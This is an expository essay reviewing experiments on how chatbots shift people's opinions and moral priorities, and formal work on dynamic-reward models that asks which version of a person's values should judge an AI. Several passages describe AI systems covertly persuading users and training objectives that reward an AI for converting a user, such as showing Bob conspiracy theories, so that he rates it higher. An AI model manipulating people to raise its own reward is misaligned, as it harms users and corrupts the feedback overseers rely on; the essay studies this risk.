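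By the third dilemma, later in the same half-hour session, the difference had almost vanished. The effect of the conversation may have worn off within minutes, or it may have been specific to the dilemma people had discussed. Because the third dilemma was new, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the effect looks more like the question-order effects described earlier than a lasting change in what people care about.

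A temporary shift can still affect a check on a learned value model. Rahman and colleagues point out that if an AI system asks people about their values in conversation, their answers may partly reflect what the conversation has just brought to mind. The shift might also affect decisions people make during the conversation, since they often consult a chatbot when they have a choice to make.

Rahman and colleagues suspect that three companies' assistants moved people in the same direction because of a cultural bias, since earlier studies found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated, rich societies. But the researchers didn't compare the assistants with human thinking partners. Discussing somebody's job offer at length with anyone might make personal ambition more salient, and the people who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the task than those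 who read. If that explains the shift, the assistants would still have influenced people, but the effect would be less specific to AI.

### Opinions

Researchers have tested opinions on a much larger scale. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an older language model, which suggested ways to continue their sentences and which the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. Participants still wrote most of their sentences themselves, but 45% of those with the favourable assistant later said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19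 for the critical one. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so regression to the mean can't explain the result. They asked for opinions only once, soon after the task, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted.

Chatbots that argue openly for a position have larger effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. In the first two experiments, AI moved them about 14 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8 points further, even though the debaters were paid to prepare and offered cash prizes. In a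 later experiment, the figure for professional canvassers was 7 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

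*Just the Facts* (2026) reports that factual arguments also matter for conspiracy beliefs. An AI system that supplied facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points. The researchers could not distinguish this effect from that of a system that was trying to persuade. A system told to persuade without using evidence had a weaker effect.

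This makes it risky to treat a large change of opinion as a change in values. Someone who hears a dozen new factual claims about a housing policy may change sides because the policy now seems more likely to help the people they already wanted to help. A reference made up of policy opinions would shift by 14 points, while one made up of the values behind them might not shift. False claims can change opinions too, so the new opinion may serve the person's values worse than the old one did.

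### How much remains months later?

Most, but not all, of the effect on opinions fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper led by Hackenburg, found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their newer experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

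The same holds for behaviour. In another experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when an AI tried to persuade them than when a professional fundraiser did. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect from talking to either the AI or the fundraisers.

These results give some reason to doubt that a five-minute chat about a teacher with a ruler would have a stronger effect two weeks later than on the day of the chat. Moral verdicts may change differently from policy opinions, but at follow-up Teng and colleagues had a few dozen participants and Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782.

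It may also matter whether the AI is trying to strengthen a view or weaken it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed a chatbot to do one or the other with people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. This is mildly reassuring about value lock-in and Charlie's therapy chatbot, which both involve an AI system reinforcing what somebody already believes. However, people who are already confident have little room to become more so. Charlie's chatbot could also reinforce his views without making him more certain, just by keeping him from having second thoughts, and an experiment lasting a few weeks would probably miss that.

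### When the AI isn't openly persuading

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday chatbot use than a 14-minute case for a housing policy. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

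Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

This experiment is the best evidence so far about covert persuasion, and it suggests that the effect is small. But a slanted assistant might get many more chances to influence moral views, because people may rarely mention an economic policy to a chatbot but often ask for advice about partners, parents and colleagues, which raises moral questions. The comparison group also had a chatbot, so the experiment measured what covert argument adds to ordinary use. Measuring the influence of ordinary use itself would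 require a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

Studies have reached different results on whether an AI changes people's views when it hasn't been told to take a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), chatbots moved political opinions when researchers told them to argue for a side. Ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

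*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used spoken conversations, did find an effect. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Compared with a control group, an AI that argued for "not far enough" moved them by −0.96, and one that argued for "too far" moved them by 0.38. An AI given no side to argue moved them by −0.37. Compared with that AI, the two persuasive versions moved opinions by similar amounts, roughly 0.6 and 0.75 points. One explanation is that the AI already leaned towards "not far enough", and arguing for "too far" had to offset that lean.

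Even a small shared lean of this kind matters for the reference, because averaging over many people removes noise but not a push in one direction. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued against each person's view, so it would have pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, and those shifts would tend to cancel in an average. If widely used assistants all slightly favoured personal ambition, they would move the average.

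### Do people notice?

People often do not notice when an AI's suggestions are imbalanced or its claims are false. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether a writing assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable, only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion noticed the imbalance. Of those who disagreed with it, 30% noticed, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. In Hackenburg's experiments, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

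Teng and colleagues also report that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence. They infer this from participants' ratings, which were about as high for the persuasive chatbot as for the one that talked about pets on both likeability and convincingness, but a person can like a chatbot and still notice its influence. Rahman and colleagues found that people's ratings of their assistant's quality, intelligence and trustworthiness did not reliably predict how far their priorities had moved. This doesn't show whether people noticed the change either, but it suggests that developers can't use satisfaction scores to find out who has been influenced.

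Telling people that an AI may influence their views might help them resist it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy positions, most of them chosen because chatbots had proved persuasive on them before. In one version, participants saw a card before the chat that disclosed the intention to persuade and reproduced the chatbot's instructions word for word. Disclosing the intention reduced persuasion. However, Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. Perhaps people can resist an argument when they know exactly what it is meant to convince them of, but not a suggested phrase that they adopt as their own. Developers also can't warn users about a bias that nobody has noticed.

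### Years of ordinary use

Participants in these experiments used the AI for at most eight weeks, while the changes in moral opinion described earlier took years. Even the rapid shift in views on same-sex relationships after 2002 averaged only about 1.3 percentage points a year within generations. If a chatbot moved opinion by 1 point every eight weeks and the effects added up, opinion would shift by 6.5 points a year, about five times as fast as it did on same-sex relationships.

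There is no evidence that the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether further conversations would sustain or compound the effect they found. If each conversation produced a separate, lasting shift of 1.9 points, ten on the same issue would produce a shift of 19 points, but if each only reminded people of the same arguments, ten might have little more effect than one. People might also learn to discount what chatbots tell them, or come to trust chatbots more, and a short experiment with paid participants can't show which.

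An experiment measuring influence over years would also need a comparison group that goes without the AI system for the whole period. Few people will give up chatbots for five years to take part in a study, and those who choose to avoid them probably differ from everyone else in other ways. Even they will be exposed to AI indirectly, through friends, teachers and newspapers that use it. The longer and more widely people use these systems, the harder it becomes to estimate what they would have thought without them.

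## Which moment's values should a learned model be checked against?

Carroll and colleagues compare the candidate moments mathematically. They specify what a person would want in each frame of mind and how an AI could move the person from one to another. They then calculate what a perfectly competent AI would do if it served each version of the person. Every rule they try either leads to influence that looks wrong in some case or rules out nearly all influence, including helpful influence.

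### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. At each step the AI is in some state of the world, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The new state depends only on the old state, the action and sometimes chance. The same reward function determines the reward at every step.

A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) lets the reward function change. It has five parts:

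- the possible states of the world
- the possible cognitive states of the person, which include anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- the actions open to the AI
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action
- one reward function for each cognitive state

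The AI can change the person, because its action helps determine the person's next cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can receive two different scores.

"Cognitive state" is a broad term, so somebody who has just learned a fact or eaten breakfast may count as having a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is an odd way to describe hunger. But when developers infer what people want, their methods pick up beliefs and appetites along with values, and nobody has a reliable way to separate them.

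In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. Bob with his original outlook and Bob as a conspiracy theorist score the AI's actions as follows.

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
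| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Each row applies to every step, whatever Bob is like at the time. Original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and influenced Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing them. Alice made the same kind of judgement in her first instruction, which was to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food.

Never showing Bob the theories is the best policy according to original Bob's scores, while always showing them is best according to influenced Bob's. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person might have. A reward function counts as one the person might have if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring.

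The baseline is the inaction policy, which always does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the course that the person's reward functions would take under this policy, or the probability of each possible course if chance is involved. A policy influences the person if it leads to probabilities different from those under inaction. Bob would have kept his original outlook under inaction, so showing him conspiracy theories even once counts as influence.

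Somebody has to choose which baseline counts as doing nothing. Studies of social media have compared a platform's recommendations with posts in date order, random recommendations, another recommender and no platform at all. For a chatbot, the baseline could be no chatbot, a search engine or last year's model. A chatbot might count as influential against one of these baselines but not another.

Bob's cognitive state can be made part of the state of the world, with one reward function that takes it into account. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once somebody has decided how to score a whole sequence of events. That decision is the difficult part, because it means choosing whether today's exposure gets the score that today's Bob would give it, or yesterday's Bob, or tomorrow's.

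### Eight objectives

Suppose the AI makes its choice once a day for ten days. Original Bob's scores total −1,000 for daily exposure and +100 for inaction. Influenced Bob's scores total +1,000 for daily exposure and −1,000 for inaction. An objective specifies whose scores to use on which days. The table covers the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. Bob starts with his original outlook unless otherwise noted.

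| Objective | What the AI maximises | The case for it | What it means for Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The sum of each day's score, given by Bob as he is that day | The person living through a moment should judge it | Show him theories every day | The AI gains by making him easier to please |
| Final | The sum of all days' scores, given by Bob as he is at the end | People refine their views over time, so hindsight is best | Show him theories every day | Earlier selves have no say, and the AI can shape the judge |
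| Initial | The sum of all days' scores, given by Bob as he was at the start | If later values don't count, there seems to be no reason to change them | Leave original Bob alone, but keep showing theories to a Bob who starts out influenced | It can entrench the starting values, and it can still change people |
| Natural-shift | The sum of each day's score, averaged over the Bobs who might have existed that day under inaction, according to their probability | It allows for growth without the AI | Leave him alone | It gives up on improving his values beyond their natural course, and it can still lead to harmful influence |
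| Constrained real-time | The real-time sum, using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | It rules out influence altogether | Leave him alone | It rules out good influence too, and often everything except inaction |
| Myopic | Today's score only, given by today's Bob | An AI that ignores the future won't plan to change him | Leave original Bob alone, but show theories to influenced Bob | It can influence people for immediate reward, and it makes the AI less capable |
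| Privileged | The sum of all days' scores, given by one version of Bob that somebody has chosen as correct | If we know who is right, we should listen to them | Depends on which Bob somebody chooses | Somebody has to choose, and the AI can still change people |
| ParetoUD | No sum: the AI picks a policy that every possible Bob rates at least as highly as inaction | No version of him is worse off because the system exists | Leave him alone | Inaction is often the only policy that qualifies |

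Five of the objectives leave original Bob alone, but Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue against discarding the other three. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once a nudge has energised her, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants nudges even for times when she is tired.

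Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so any objective that leaves Bob alone also leaves Diana on the couch. Many people will think the AI should protect Bob and encourage Diana. Others will say Diana, when tired, is entitled to be left in peace, and Carroll and colleagues find the nudging policy hard to assess. But anyone who wants the AI to treat them differently must appeal to something the scores leave out, such as how the change came about or whether the new beliefs are true. The kidney choices raised the same problem, and Keswani and colleagues also say the right response depends on what caused the change.

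### Letting later selves judge

The real-time objective is close to some current practice. Tomašev and colleagues note that personalised assistants take the user's currently inferred preferences as their target. For Bob, ten days of exposure have a real-time total of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, because original Bob objects on the first day and influenced Bob approves on the other nine. Inaction totals 100. Over two days the AI would leave him alone, since exposure totals 0 and inaction 20. From three days onwards, exposure has the higher total, so the AI would convert him.

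If original Bob and influenced Bob could each change his score to outweigh the other's, the scores would no longer measure how good or bad each finds one exposure. A defender of the real-time objective might say that original Bob should give −10,000 instead of −100 if conversion would ruin the rest of his life. But influenced Bob could raise his own score in reply, and original Bob could then lower his further, with no natural end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

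Adding up scores from different selves can even lead to a result that none of them wants. In another of their examples, a person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over ten days, inaction earns 10 × 5 = 50, while influence on every day but the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. By this total, the AI should keep influencing someone who would always rather it didn't, because the influenced self scores both options higher. Defending this conclusion requires believing that the higher scores mean the person is better off, and that this matters more than what they consistently want.

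Under the final objective, the AI should show Bob the theories even with only one day, because the Bob who exists afterwards will score the exposure at +100. If the AI does nothing, the Bob who exists afterwards will score that at only 10.

Hindsight can mislead even when no AI has influenced a person's values. In an example from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. She much prefers to wait. Yet if she conceived now, she would probably love that child so much that she would prefer having them to having any other. Her later approval would be sincere, but it would be a poor reason to conceive now. Smaller choices can have a similar effect. *Constructive Alignment* cites psychological research showing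 that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

A person can also end up regretting whichever option she chooses. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that the book would disappoint her, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will regret not having written a book that would have met them. A model's advice to Cheragh would therefore fail a check against her later judgement whichever option it recommended.

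### Holding the AI to the starting values

These problems are a reason to check the model against the values people held before the AI had any effect. Bob's original scores then apply throughout, and the AI leaves him alone.

But Bob may have become a conspiracy theorist before the developers first asked him, through friends or an earlier AI system. His initial values would then be the influenced ones, and the best policy by those values is to show him conspiracy theories every day. If he recovered his old outlook, the same standard would require the AI to convert him back, whatever he now said. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, a version of value lock-in that concerns one person's interactions with a system rather than a whole society. As with Charlie and his therapy chatbot, asking Bob again later may not undo the lock-in.

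Lock-in keeps people as they were, but serving someone's starting values can also take those values away. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man they call Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would come to dislike it.

Under the initial objective, the assistant should make Derek a poet and keep encouraging him, because he was ambitious when he set the scores and valued poetry above all. But that life turns him into someone who doesn't want it and scores it at −10 a step. The change in his values is a side effect of giving him the life he wanted, and the AI gains nothing from it.

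The final objective also gives an odd result here. The best policy is to encourage Derek at every step except the last. This is presumably because his old ambition returns when the encouragement ends, and the ambitious Derek looks back on the poetry with approval.

An everyday example has the same structure. A man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. If an AI frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three, he will drink two, the amount he originally wanted. The outcome's score rises from −1 to 0 under his original values, but it is −5 under his new ones because he is anxious and still missing his target.

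The natural-shift objective is meant to keep what is good about the starting values while allowing for growth. It scores each day by the values the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing. If Bob starts out influenced, his original outlook would return after one day of inaction. The objective therefore uses influenced Bob's values for the first day and original Bob's values for the other nine. The best policy shows him one more batch of theories and then stops, for a total of 100 + 9 × 10 = 190.

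However, this works only if nobody resets the baseline. Suppose the AI recalculates its policy every morning, starting from Bob's current outlook. Each morning the calculation calls for one more exposure, so the exposures never end. A check on a chatbot could fail in the same way if developers measured each new version against people who had been using the previous one. Each version might add little influence, and nobody would measure the total.

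Even with a fixed baseline, the natural-shift objective does not protect Derek. He would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the AI, so the objective still uses the ambitious Derek's values, and the AI pushes him into poetry. Natural change is also not always good. If Bob's friends would have turned him into a conspiracy theorist anyway, the objective uses the conspiracy theorist's values. The constrained real-time objective does protect Derek, because it forbids any departure from the course his values would have taken. It would also forbid the work of therapists and teachers, who try to change how people see things.

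### Acting only where every self agrees

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow good influence without first defining it. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD" in the name) if, for every reward function the person might come to have:

expected total under the policy ≥ expected total under the inaction policy

Each self scores the whole sequence of events by its own values. Nobody adds the scores of different selves together, so it doesn't matter if one self uses bigger numbers than another. The "Pareto" part requires the AI to choose, from the policies that pass, one that it can't improve for some self without making it worse for another.

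Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor's future self in either career will think that career was best, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all three selves, including the stuck one, agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage either career but doesn't determine which.

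Bob's selves have no such common ground. Original Bob scores inaction above every other policy, so he vetoes every exposure. Inaction is also the only policy that passes for Derek and Diana. An objection from any one of a person's possible selves is enough to stop the AI, and most advice worth having will disappoint some version of the person who receives it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable for a system that recommends conspiracy theories, but severe for one that helps people become more active.

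The veto also grows with the AI's abilities, because a possible self counts if any policy could bring it about, even a policy nobody intends to use. An assistant that can barely persuade anyone has to satisfy only a few possible selves, all much like the current user, while a very persuasive one has to satisfy everyone it could turn the user into, including a fanatic who objects to ordinary kindness. The AI could therefore be barred from a harmless action because a self it will never bring about would object.

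Requiring unanimity also offers limited protection. ParetoUD permits the AI to frighten the man who drinks too little water. Every self he might become wants him to drink at least two units, so each prefers the result to inaction. Yet his reward falls from −1, when he is mildly disappointed, to −5, when he is anxious. This can happen because each self judges only what happens in the world, not whether it is good to become that self. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another. People do have preferences about such changes, and the man might well accept drinking less to avoid becoming anxious.

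### An idealised self

If none of a person's actual selves is a reliable judge, a better-informed version of that person might be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an extremely powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In Carroll and colleagues' classification, this is a privileged objective that uses the values of a hypothetical person who will never exist.

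The simplest case involves a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would have asked for his *extrapolated volition*, and uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

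- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person now. Fred would accept box B at once. Other conclusions might take years of education, or be incomprehensible to him.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Fred might develop in several directions, depending on chance or on decisions he hasn't made yet.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Someone who would complain about getting a banana, and also about not getting one, is muddled in this sense. So is Cheragh.

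Yudkowsky limits the authority of idealised selves. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. Warnings from a distant self should therefore count for more than positive instructions. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

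This asymmetry has some of ParetoUD's caution without giving every possible self a veto. It works well for Bob, because a better-informed Bob would presumably warn against turning him into a conspiracy theorist. It helps Diana less, because she needs a positive push.

Extrapolated volition can serve as a reference for checking a learned value model only when the extrapolation is short. Suppose a model predicts that Fred would want box B if he knew it held the diamond. Someone can test this by telling him and asking again, but nobody can test a prediction of what Fred would want after a century of thought. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI works out the extrapolation from what it knows about people's minds. A check would then compare one model's account of human values with another's, and both might contain the same mistake. Yudkowsky also warns that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's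 volition does not make it one.

Even the short test involves influence, because somebody has to decide which facts to tell Fred and how to explain them. This influence is harmless when the fact is the location of a diamond, but on a question about housing policy or punishment, the choice of facts may determine the answer. If an AI system chooses the facts, it has partly shaped the idealised judge.

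Carroll and colleagues doubt that any practical method could work out what such a judge would want. Inferring what people would want without their biases requires knowing exactly how those biases distort their answers, and people can't put themselves in an ideal frame of mind to report what they would want. The poet example raises a further problem. Even if Derek's ambition were his one true value, serving it would still turn him into someone who no longer had it.

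### Weighing past, present and future selves

To combine the values of a person's different selves, Pettigrew treats the person as a group with those selves as its members. The value of an option is then:

sum over all the ways things could turn out of [how likely that outcome is, given the option × weighted average of the selves' scores for it]

The weights add up to 1. The likelihoods come from the present self alone because, Pettigrew argues, all the selves aim for accurate beliefs, so the others have no complaint if the present self has taken account of all the evidence. But a future self could reasonably object to a decision based only on the present self's values.

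One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who is choosing between careers as a conservation officer and a police officer. Conservation suits her present values, which include self-direction. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, but it would probably make her care more about conformity. She would then be slightly happier in the police than she would be in conservation with her present values. The following scores are invented for illustration.

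| | Present Aneri's score | Future Aneri's score |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 7 | 7 |
| Police | 3 | 8 |

With equal weights, conservation scores 7 and the police 5.5, so Aneri should choose conservation. If her future self has 90% of the weight, the police score higher, at 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.5. The two options tie when her future self has 80% of the weight.

The two scores for future Aneri belong to different possible selves, because the police officer will exist only if Aneri joins the police. Pettigrew's rule is designed for this, and judges each possible outcome by the scores of the selves who would exist in it. This is sensible when Aneri is choosing for herself, but an AI choosing on her behalf can create future selves who approve of its choice, and the rule will count their scores.

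Bob's case is an example of how this could happen. Suppose each of his selves scores the whole outcome as it would score a single exposure. If only two selves vote, one from before the exposures and one from after, with equal weights, exposure averages (−100 + 100) ÷ 2 = 0. Inaction scores 10, because both selves then have the original outlook, so the AI should not go ahead. If there is instead one voter for each of the ten days, the first scores exposure at −100 and the other nine at +100. The average is 80, so the AI should go ahead.

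The rule favors exposure whenever influenced selves hold more than 55% of the weight. Suppose Bob will live to 90, and each year of his life counts equally from birth. If an AI converts him on his fortieth birthday, influenced Bob gets 50 of the 90 years, or 55.6%, which is just above the threshold. If it waits until he turns 41, the share falls to 54.4%, which is below it. The rule therefore rewards early influence, and it would be especially dangerous in an AI that talks to children.

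An AI could also shift the average by changing how strongly people feel. A weighted average makes sense only if all the selves score on the same scale. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem and compares it to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. If influenced Bob scored exposure at +300 because he had become more excitable, two equally weighted Bobs would average +100, and exposure would beat inaction. Someone would have to decide whether he cared three times as much or just used bigger numbers.

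One could give no weight to selves that the AI has produced. But that would also ignore the pupil who is grateful for a good tutor, unless somebody can say which changes deserve respect. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but see other problems with it. If the AI recalculates the weights at each decision, it may abandon plans halfway through. It is also unclear whether the weights can be separated from the scores. Original Bob scores exposure at −100 even at times when he would enjoy it, and that score may already include his opinion of how much a happy conspiracy theorist's happiness should count.

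The result of averaging also depends on how much detail the question contains. Pettigrew imagines two friends deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura would enjoy a biography of the president (3) and hate a political drama (−5). Noni's scores are the reverse. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind of film she likes, so each expects a value of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, which beats staying at home at 0. They therefore agree to go, even though their average score is −1 whichever kind of film it is, which is worse than staying at home.

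A person's earlier and later selves could seem to agree when they don't. Both might approve of "a fair tax system" but mean opposite policies by it. Pettigrew proposes describing the options in enough detail to cover everything any of the selves cares about. A check on a learned value model would need similarly detailed questions, including details that matter only to people who don't exist yet.

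### From training targets to references

Carroll and colleagues compare objectives that developers could train an AI to maximise. They don't propose them as references for checking a learned value model. The table's translation of these objectives into references is an inference from their work.

| Objective | Corresponding reference | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Answers collected before the person uses the system | They go out of date, and other AI systems may already have influenced them |
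| Real-time and myopic | Answers given at the time of each action | The system may have helped to produce them |
| Final | Answers given when looking back | The system has had even longer to influence them, and people tend to approve of what they chose |
| Natural-shift | Current answers from comparable people who haven't used the system | They estimate the average effect of the system but not what one person would have thought |
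| Constrained real-time | Current answers, accepted only if users' values have developed as non-users' have | A good tutor would fail |
| Privileged | Answers from people, or under conditions, that somebody has chosen as best for judging | The result depends on who does the choosing |
| ParetoUD | Answers from every self the person might become, any of whom can object | Most of these selves will never exist to answer |

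The real-time and myopic objectives share a row because they use the same judge and differ only in how far ahead the AI plans. This difference matters a great deal in training, but it doesn't change whom a developer should ask.

Choosing the wrong moment also has different consequences in a check than in training. An AI trained on the wrong version of Bob has a reason to turn him into that version, while a check against the wrong version gives the wrong grade. For example, a learned value model might predict that Bob would score exposure at +100. On the first morning, that prediction is wrong. If the system shows him the theories that day, the same prediction is right by the next morning, although nobody has improved the model. The grade becomes a reason to change Bob only if developers use it to reward or select systems.

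A training objective has to settle whose scores take priority, since the AI can only do one thing at a time. Checking has the advantage that a developer can compare the model with several references and report each result separately, which shows differences that an average would hide. If the model matches people's answers from before they used the system but not their current ones, it may be out of date. If it matches only their current answers, it may have kept up with a change of mind or helped to cause it. Comparing these people with similar people who haven't used the system can help show which.

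Among these references, the answers collected beforehand are especially useful as evidence because they are the only ones from the users themselves that the system cannot have affected. That doesn't make them wiser, as lock-in shows. Developers can't go back and collect them later. Ordinary preference data records what someone thinks of an answer in their current frame of mind, but developers could also ask users what should happen if their views changed. Original Bob had a view about what should happen if he became a conspiracy theorist, and somebody has to ask him for it before he becomes one.

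## When does training reward an AI for changing the people it learns from?

If an AI system has shifted the answers that a check uses as its reference, the damage to the check depends partly on why they shifted. If a chatbot changes its users' values by accident, the change could move them away from what its learned value model predicts as easily as towards it. But if training rewarded the chatbot for changes that earned it better ratings, its users will tend to have moved towards approving of what it does. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that the model was right about them, because training could have produced that agreement even if the model had been wrong at the start.

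### Influence incentives

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it changes how the person's reward functions develop:

for every best policy: P(course of the reward functions | that policy) ≠ P(course of the reward functions | inaction policy)

Training gives an AI an incentive to change people only if every one of the best policies changes them. If even one of those policies leaves people as they would have been, the AI can follow it without losing reward.

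The definition doesn't require the AI to gain from the change. An assistant that serves Derek's initial ambition has an influence incentive because every best policy makes him a poet, even though the assistant gains nothing from his new dislike of poetry. Derek's case is less troubling for a check, since he ends up disliking what the assistant does and would say so. The problem is more serious when the AI gains because people have changed, as it does with Bob under the real-time objective.

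### More time can make influence pay

Under that objective, as the earlier totals showed, converting Bob pays from the third day. Compared with leaving him alone, it costs the AI 110 points on the first day and gains 90 on every later day, so over H days it pays if:

90 × (H − 1) > 110

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the AI adds up reward. Their theorem covers cases with two reward functions, an original and an influenced one. A particular action takes the person from the first to the second, there is no way back, and chance plays no part. Write r̄ for average reward per step over an unlimited future, with each step scored by the person as they are at the time. The condition is that, for some positive number ε:

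r̄(a policy followed after influence) − r̄(the best policy that never influences) > ε

If this holds, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive for any sufficiently long horizon. As in Bob's case, the AI loses a fixed amount of reward once by changing someone, then gains at every step, so the gains eventually exceed the loss. Bob doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because he recovers after a day of inaction. A Bob who stayed converted would meet them, with averages of 100 and 10, and converting him would also produce a net gain in reward from the third day.

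The condition can hold whether or not the change is good for the person. For example, it can hold when a pupil comes to love mathematics or when a user becomes easier to please.

The theorem applies only to the real-time objective, so it doesn't show that every way of training an AI has this problem. But Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to that objective. These systems usually maximise total engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

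### Why a short horizon is no cure

Stopping the AI from looking far ahead prevents some influence. A system that counts reward over five steps can't learn a strategy that takes ten, and it has no reason to start one that loses reward at first and takes ten steps to make it up. A horizon of two days is short enough to protect Bob.

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as a counterexample. A misleading headline gets more engagement today, but it disillusions the user with the recommendations, which lowers engagement from then on. In the following example, the scores are invented, and a single piece of clickbait disillusions the user permanently.

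| | Clickbait | Good article |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 12 | 10 |
| Disillusioned user | 4 | 3 |

With a horizon of one day, the system always chooses clickbait, because clickbait earns 12 rather than 10 on the first day and 4 rather than 3 on every day after. With a horizon of two days, it starts with a good article, because a good article followed by clickbait earns 22, while clickbait on both days earns 16. If it makes a new two-day plan every morning, it chooses a good article every day.

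Lengthening the horizon thus removes the incentive for clickbait but creates the incentive to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues say that removing the clickbait incentive was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. No single horizon is safe in general, and to choose one for a particular product, developers would need to know which kinds of influence are possible and how soon each yields reward.

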